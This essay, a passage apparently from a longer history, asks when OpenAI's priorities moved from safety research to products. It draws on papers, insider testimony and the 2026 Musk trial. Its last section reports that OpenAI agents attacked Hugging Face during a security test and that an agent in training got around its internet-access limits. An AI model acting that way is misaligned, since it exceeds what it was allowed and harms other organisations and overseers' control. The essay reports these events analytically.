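| Labellers' agreement with researchers | 46% on Reddit summaries (25% by chance) | 77% (50% by chance) |
| Main weakness | Copied whole sentences | Wrote longer summaries, which raised its scores |

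The smaller model trained on human feedback beat the summaries that Reddit users wrote 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate such summaries, did so 43% of the time. The larger feedback model still won about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length. It also summarised news articles nearly as well as people did, although it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

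In early 2022 OpenAI used the same method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' written instructions, and made it the default for paying customers.

### A research programme or a product plan?

The researchers gave safety reasons for turning to language. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that people express complicated values in words, and that an AI system may have to explain itself to the person judging it. For the second point they cited the 2018 papers on debate and amplification, two methods that depend on a person and a machine being able to discuss a problem. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated "in part" by longer-term worries about AI systems that don't do what people want. They argued that a model that invents facts in a summary does little harm, but that mistakes will become harder to notice and more dangerous as people give AI systems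 more important work.

Stated reasons are weak evidence of motive on their own, but these fit what the same people had written before OpenAI had investors. In July 2017, Amodei named conversation as a natural use for human feedback, and in 2018 "AI Safety via Debate" described dialogue systems as not yet good enough. GPT-2 removed that obstacle. Researchers who wanted to try their method on language would have had good reason to do so in 2019, whoever owned OpenAI.

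There is also a reasonable case that the motives were commercial. The 2019 paper described reward learning for language as a key to making the technique "practical and safe", and customers pay for practical methods. It appeared two months after OpenAI agreed to license technology to Microsoft. Summarizing text has obvious uses in an office, unlike making a robot do backflips. OpenAI had a product by the time of the 2020 paper, and a small model that outperforms one ten times larger is cheaper to run.

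The earlier paper's timing is weak evidence that the Microsoft deal prompted the research. The project collected tens of thousands of human judgments before the paper appeared in September, so it had probably begun before Microsoft signed in July. The work also included generating cheerful continuations of novels, an unlikely choice for a team told to build something for Microsoft.

OpenAI also gave away much of the work, publishing code and some of the human choices from the 2019 study, and later all 64,832 comparisons from the 2020 study. A company that saw human feedback mainly as a commercial advantage would have been foolish to give competitors the data. But OpenAI was less generous with the models. The 2019 code worked only with the smallest GPT-2, and the 2020 code only with the 1.3-billion-parameter models.

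Dated internal documents would best distinguish the two explanations. A 2018 plan to use human feedback on language would favour the research-programme explanation, because OpenAI had no agreement to license its models then. A 2019 or 2020 request from managers for better summaries would favour the product version of the commercial explanation. A sudden increase in human-feedback staff after the product launched would also favour it, if debate and other unsaleable work got no new staff.

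The team's next projects fit both explanations, that customers were driving the research and that the 2018 programme was. The 2018 programme would have led the team to tasks too large for one person to judge, and in September 2021 OpenAI's researchers published a method for summarising whole books. A model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so a person could check each step without reading the book, which is close to the idea behind iterated amplification. Pressure from customers would have moved the research towards whatever they complained about. InstructGPT, which followed a few months later, dealt with a complaint any customer might have made, that GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions.

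Most plausibly, safety research explains why the method existed and why its inventors tried it on language, while customers help explain why OpenAI made it central to its business. Historians will overrate the influence of customers if they know only InstructGPT, and miss it if they stop at the 2019 paper.

### Work that nobody could sell

OpenAI's researchers kept publishing safety research with no clear use in a product. In November 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a free set of simulated worlds for studying safe exploration, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In them, a robot has to reach a target or press a button while avoiding hazards and fragile objects.

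Safety Gym rewards a robot for completing its task and records its dangerous acts in a separate score. The researcher sets a limit on that second score to specify how much damage is acceptable. With a single score, a designer has to decide in advance how many broken vases one success is worth. If the penalty for damage is too low, the robot smashes things to save time, and if it is too high, the robot may not move at all.

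The three researchers found that a fairly simple method, which raises the penalty whenever the robot exceeds its safety limit, kept the robot within that limit better than constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate method that Achiam had helped invent in 2017. Publishing a test that his own method failed was good science, and OpenAI earned nothing from it.

Olah, who had moved from Google to OpenAI, led research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In March 2020 he and his colleagues described parts of an image-recognition network that responded to curves, and others that combined simpler features to detect objects. One part detected cars by combining windows above with wheels below. If researchers could understand networks this way, they might find dangerous behaviour before it caused harm.

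The network they examined was a Google design from 2014, and OpenAI did not sell image recognition. Understanding networks might eventually have helped OpenAI build better ones, so a determined defender of the broad version could call this work an investment. The product version explains it less well, because a manager who wanted saleable results would have been unlikely to start with a competitor's six-year-old network.

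Work on debate also continued. The 2018 paper had used a simple program as its judge, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued and people judged. Dishonest debaters often won by being vague, using a word in one sense and then switching to another when their opponent attacked the claim. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, which let a debater hold the opponent to the meaning of an earlier statement. This made lying harder, but their work also showed that the original rules were too weak, which would not have helped anyone using debate as advertising.

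These projects show that OpenAI continued to do research without a market in the first two years after the restructuring, though they can't establish whether such research kept its share of the organization's effort.

### Too many changes at once

OpenAI's researchers would have had new reasons to study language even without investors. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, described in 2020, had 175 billion. Larger models wrote much better, so researchers had more reason to judge their text and study their mistakes. OpenAI's staff also nearly doubled between mid-2017 and March 2019, so it could take up more subjects.

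Researchers elsewhere were also applying human feedback to language. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Böhm and colleagues were also training a model to summarise news from human ratings in 2019, and that others had already tried human feedback on translation and dialogue. OpenAI's restructuring can't explain what those groups did, so their work makes it more likely that OpenAI's safety team would have turned to language anyway.

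Comparing OpenAI with DeepMind might control for some of the causes that affected both labs. Suppose, with invented figures, that language papers rose from 10% to 60% of OpenAI's safety research between 2018 and 2021, and from 10% to 45% of DeepMind's. DeepMind's rise of 35 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the change across the field, which leaves 15 of OpenAI's 50 points that were particular to OpenAI.

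Even those 15 points would not measure the effect of investors, because OpenAI also had GPT-3, which DeepMind did not, and launched a product in 2020. The calculation also assumes that the two laboratories would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That is doubtful because their strengths were so different, with DeepMind still best known for systems that played games.

The effect of larger models is also hard to separate from that of the restructuring, because the restructuring was partly responsible for them. Microsoft's investment helped pay for the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, so a historian who subtracts the effect of larger models will also subtract some of what the investors did. The result would estimate the effect of owing someone a return. A historian who leaves the effect of larger models in would instead estimate the effect of having a lot of money, since a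 donor who gave OpenAI a billion dollars' worth of computing might have moved its safety research towards language just as surely.

The year 2019 is also an imprecise dividing line, because some of that year's papers include work that began before the restructuring. Several of the researchers named here left around the end of 2020, so later papers partly reflect who remained.

Comparing the people and computing devoted to safety each year with OpenAI's totals would be more useful than listing more papers. Amodei's estimate of the safety team's size in July 2017 is a starting point, but OpenAI has not published yearly figures to compare it with.

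## When do people who were there say the priorities changed?

People who worked at OpenAI or sat on its board date the change in its priorities from 2017 to the years after ChatGPT's release, partly because they describe different changes. Musk objects to OpenAI having investors. Dario Amodei, who ran the safety team and left at the end of 2020, objects to how its leaders behaved. Rosie Campbell, who arrived in 2021, describes a research laboratory that slowly became a product company. Her account is the most directly relevant to how the staff spent their time, and she places the change well after the March 2019 restructuring.

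Most of the people who have spoken publicly either left OpenAI unhappy or have a lot to gain from its success. Staff who noticed no change, or didn't mind it, had less reason to give interviews about it.

### Musk and Altman on the for-profit company

Musk told the jury at the spring 2026 trial that it was "not OK to steal a charity" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). His lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had abandoned the founding mission and made themselves rich through a for-profit company (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). On their account, OpenAI's priorities changed when its leaders created that company in March 2019, or when they decided to create it.

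Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk also said the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. His own conduct doesn't fit this well. In 2017 he wanted most of the equity in a for-profit OpenAI, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. Achiam testified that in February 2018 Musk wanted to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared another company would reach it first (The American Bazaar, 2026).

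Musk left the board thirteen months before OpenAI announced OpenAI LP. He can testify about what the founders told him, but he wasn't there to see what the for-profit company did to safety research.

Altman argued that OpenAI had kept its aim when it changed its structure. He testified that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI also argued that nobody had promised Musk it would stay a nonprofit forever.

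The charity's finances support the claim that OpenAI needed money, but that need explains only why it took on investors, not what happened to safety research afterward.

Altman was also defending his seat on OpenAI's board, since Musk wanted the court to remove him. Altman has said that he owns no stake in OpenAI, but Musk's lawyers pointed out that he has stakes in companies it deals with. Axios names the payments firm Stripe, the fusion company Helion and the chip designer Cerebras. He could therefore gain financially from OpenAI's growth through these companies.

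### Why the founders of Anthropic left

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who was vice president of safety and policy, and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. People often say they left because they objected to Microsoft's investment or to selling AI. If that were right, the departures would be strong evidence that 2019 was the turning point, because many of the people who knew OpenAI's early safety work best would have left for that reason.

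In November 2024, Dario Amodei said it was "False" that he and his colleagues had left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, though he said there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He also denied that they had left because they disliked commercialization, and pointed out that he had helped build GPT-3, the model OpenAI sold, and had been "involved in commercialization" himself.

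Amodei's explanations for leaving OpenAI have become sharper. In July 2023 he said only that he belonged to a group that strongly believed larger models would keep improving but that size alone would not make them safe. He said the group trusted each other and wanted to work together (Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023)). By June 2026 he was accusing OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty. In a Bloomberg interview, transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that disagreements over safety were "not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it was hard to stay because he felt he could not trust people or believe their stated reasons.

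Business Today (2026) summarised that interview as saying that he left because of concerns about safety and governance. This is roughly right, but it loses the distinction he was drawing. His complaint was that leaders did not mean what they said about safety, rather than that they chose the wrong safety policy.

Because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Amodei gains if customers and recruits think OpenAI's leaders are dishonest. He would also gain from the story that OpenAI sold out while he refused to, which makes his denial of it somewhat more credible. But he couldn't easily condemn commercialization, because Anthropic sells AI models and has raised billions from Amazon and Google. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he has admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

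Some older evidence suggests that Amodei distrusted Altman by mid-2019. According to Tech Brew, which draws on Amodei's private notes, his main safety demand in the Microsoft negotiations was to preserve the Charter's promise to help a rival that came close to building AGI first. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's fuller account, in which Amodei recalled thinking that "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

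The provision is not in doubt, since Judge Gonzalez Rogers listed mergers among the decisions that needed Microsoft's approval. "Eighty per cent" looks like an exaggeration, because OpenAI could still have stopped competing with a rival and helped it without a legal merger. But in March 2019 OpenAI had said it would merge with such a rival even if investors got nothing, and four months later it gave one investor the power to block such a merger. This is the best evidence that July 2019 was a turning point, because OpenAI weakened a specific safety promise in return for money.

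Amodei's denial is compatible with these notes. He could have accepted Microsoft's money, objected to the veto, and lost trust in Altman over how he handled it. He also stayed for about eighteen months afterwards, so the deal alone evidently didn't make him leave.

Hao's account is similar. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, she writes that Anthropic's founders disagreed with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilization, and that this made his conduct look far worse to them. They objected to his lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and to what they saw as a habit of telling people whatever would get them to agree. Hao gives more weight to the disagreement about danger than Amodei did in 2026, but she doesn't say that the founders left because OpenAI took investment.

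The journalist Keach Hagey adds less high-minded reasons. According to The Decoder's summary of her report, Amodei and Brockman argued early on about whether OpenAI might one day sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which Amodei found unacceptable and Brockman did not. Later they fought over who controlled the language models, and Amodei resented being left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. Some of this is ordinary office rivalry that could have happened in a charity too.

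Amodei also told Fridman that safety had in a way "always been part of OpenAI's messaging", and asked how it could become more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". Amodei joined in July 2016 and recruited for the safety team himself. If he meant that OpenAI's leaders had always valued safety partly as a recruiting message, his remark supports the broad version of the commercial explanation for the charity years, well before March 2019. However, he said this eight years after he joined, when he was head of a competitor.

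### A research laboratory in 2021

Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and that people commonly talked about AGI and safety. She said it became more like a "product-focused organization" over time.

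Campbell arrived in 2021, about two years after OpenAI took on investors and at least six months after it launched its first product. If either change had quickly pushed safety aside, she should have noticed, so her testimony is fairly strong evidence against a sudden collapse of the research culture in March 2019, July 2019 or June 2020.

But she did not work at OpenAI during its nonprofit years, so she had no way to tell whether it was even more devoted to research in 2018. She also joined after Anthropic's founders had left, so she is comparing the OpenAI of 2024 with one that had already lost many of its early safety researchers.

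By 2024 Campbell belonged to the AGI Readiness team, which thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team was especially worried that a few companies would control most of the world's AI, Piedmont Exedra reports. The Superalignment team worked on keeping AI systems under human control. OpenAI closed both teams that year. It offered their members the chance to look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none in which she could do the work she wanted. She told the jury that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work.

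The closures are better evidence than anyone's impression of the culture, because they don't depend on memory. But we can't tell from them how much safety research stopped, since some of the staff may have continued it on other teams.

Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that significant funding was probably necessary, though she doubted that the mission needed so much computing. If she accepted that need for money, she and Altman disagreed less about March 2019 than their opposing sides in the case suggest. She objected to what OpenAI became several years after it took the money.

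### The board crisis of 2023

Tasha McCauley, one of the few witnesses who saw OpenAI both before and after the restructuring, sat on its board from November 2018 to November 2023. In a video deposition played at the trial, she said she was at first "cautiously optimistic" because OpenAI was oriented around its mission and "structured to resist pressure from investors".

OpenAI had no investors in November 2018. McCauley may have been conflating her first months with the years that followed, or she may already have known of the plans for OpenAI LP. In either case, she thought the board could resist pressure from investors as long as managers kept it informed, so her optimism did not depend on OpenAI remaining a pure charity.

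By 2023 she no longer believed they were doing so. McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. She also described a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty. Helen Toner, another director, also testified about the decision to dismiss him. Musk's lawyers used her testimony, along with Murati's and Sutskever's, to attack Altman's credibility. Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) notes that both men had faced such criticisms before.

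The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days. McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman had been phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". McCauley and Toner both lost their seats. That gave them a grievance, but two executives, Murati and Sutskever, had raised their own doubts before the dismissal. Murati told staff that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI, according to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025).

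Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman is harder to explain by self-interest, because removing a successful chief executive put his own stake in OpenAI at risk. When he changed sides a few days later to save the company, he was also protecting that stake, so the vote is much better evidence of conviction than the reversal.

In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) read the November 2023 crisis as a victory for commercial interests, since the board used the power it had been given to protect the mission and lost. This explains Altman's return well but his dismissal less well, because the directors complained mainly about honesty and oversight, and any charity's board could dismiss a chief executive for those reasons. Microsoft's computers and the employees' equity had also been weakening the board for years, so the change in power probably came before outsiders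 found out about it that November.

Some of the testimony connected honesty with safety more directly. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was asked to assume that Molo's claim was true, so his answer is not evidence that it was.

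Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, left for Anthropic in 2024. Nolan reports that he wrote publicly that OpenAI had let safety culture and processes "take a back seat to shiny products". He was joining a competitor, but he also knew what OpenAI's largest safety team was and wasn't getting. His complaint was about products, so it can hardly apply to the years before June 2020. He can't tell us much about OpenAI as a charity, because he was at DeepMind when he worked with OpenAI on human preferences in 2017.

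### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

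In Musk's 2024 lawsuit, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury found that any harm he suffered came before those dates. The court held that he knew, or reasonably should have known, about the move towards a for-profit structure years before he sued (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026).

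Historians should be careful with these accounts, because the time limit gave both sides a reason to argue about dates. Musk needed the decisive harm to have come late, while OpenAI needed it to have come early, or at least to have been obvious early. Campbell's testimony that the culture changed after 2021 helped Musk's case on timing as well as on the mission. That may help explain why his lawyers wanted her as a witness, but it doesn't make her testimony false.

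The verdict also concerned what Musk could have known about OpenAI's structure, which was public from March 2019. A for-profit company can exist for years before it changes how people work, so the jury's verdict on Musk and Campbell's account of the culture could both be right.

Musk called the result a technicality and wrote that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to be limited to a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. If they are right, even a successful appeal might not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, unless it led to another trial.

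### Comparing the dates

What each person could have seen matters as much as whose side they were on.

| Person | Time at OpenAI | Inside the charity before March 2019? | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Co-chair until February 2018 | Yes | Suing OpenAI, owns a competitor |
| Altman | From the founding | Yes | Chief executive and defendant |
| Dario Amodei | July 2016 to end of 2020 | Yes | Runs a competitor |
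| McCauley | Director, November 2018 to November 2023 | For four months | Lost her seat after the crisis |
| Campbell | 2021 to 2024 | No | OpenAI closed her team |
| Leike | Left in 2024 | No | Joined a competitor |

The three people who knew the charity best also have the most at stake. McCauley is the most useful exception, but as a director she saw what managers chose to show her, and she complained about that.

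| Candidate date | What changed | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Leaders began to plan a for-profit | The founders' emails, then Brockman's journal | Plans are not yet a change in the work |
| March 2019 | Investors could earn returns | The legal structure, and Musk's complaint | Campbell still found a research laboratory in 2021 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invested | The merger veto in Amodei's notes | Amodei denies leaving over the deal |
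| June 2020 | OpenAI had a product to sell | Complaints about products cannot apply earlier | Campbell joined after this date too |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT brought a mass market | It falls within the period Campbell and Leike criticised | Pressure for revenue had begun before it |

Mid-2017 is the right cut-off for judging whether people at OpenAI did safety research before they had investors in mind. But it doesn't work well as the date when their priorities changed, because in 2018 OpenAI published research on debate and amplification, neither of which it could have sold.

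March 2019 is an exact date, but few insiders experienced it as the point when priorities changed. Even Amodei, who was there and had good reason to criticise OpenAI, does not name the creation of OpenAI LP as his reason for leaving. July 2019 is a better date for showing how investors affected the company's promises, because the merger veto was a specific concession to one investor.

Product pressure most likely grew between June 2020 and 2023, without a single turning point. ChatGPT probably added a lot to pressure that already existed, since the revenue goal in Murati's notes and the unapproved test in India both date from 2022, and ChatGPT came out with only a month of that year left. If the pressure did grow over those years, comparing safety research from 2018 with research from late 2019 would miss most of the effect of commercialization, because most of it came later.

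### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 counts somewhat against the view that commercial goals had permanently taken priority over safety by then. In July its AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

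In September an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

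These decisions can be read as a sign of conviction because they were expensive and came at a bad time. Bloomberg reported that same month that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who cared only about the next quarter would presumably have preferred a new model in October. If OpenAI's leaders had stopped caring about safety in 2019 or 2022, they might have released the model with a few restrictions and hoped those were enough.

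The case for outside pressure is at least as strong. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, a US senator had opened an investigation into it, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Another attack could have led to lawsuits and new laws and frightened customers, so even a company that cared only about money had good reason to stop. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, because few businesses would want to give it access to their systems.

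The August pause was also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. It had placed the model in its highest category of cybersecurity risk, though the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The shelved model is better evidence of conviction than the pauses, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted before the model reached the public. But regulators, customers and rivals were watching by then, so OpenAI also had people to impress. Knowing who made the decision, and what they said about what OpenAI would lose, would help clarify the motive. Conviction is more plausible if managers held the model back before anyone asked them to. If the Foundation's safety committee overruled managers who wanted to release it, the decision was largely due to the powers that the attorneys general insisted on preserving in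 2025.
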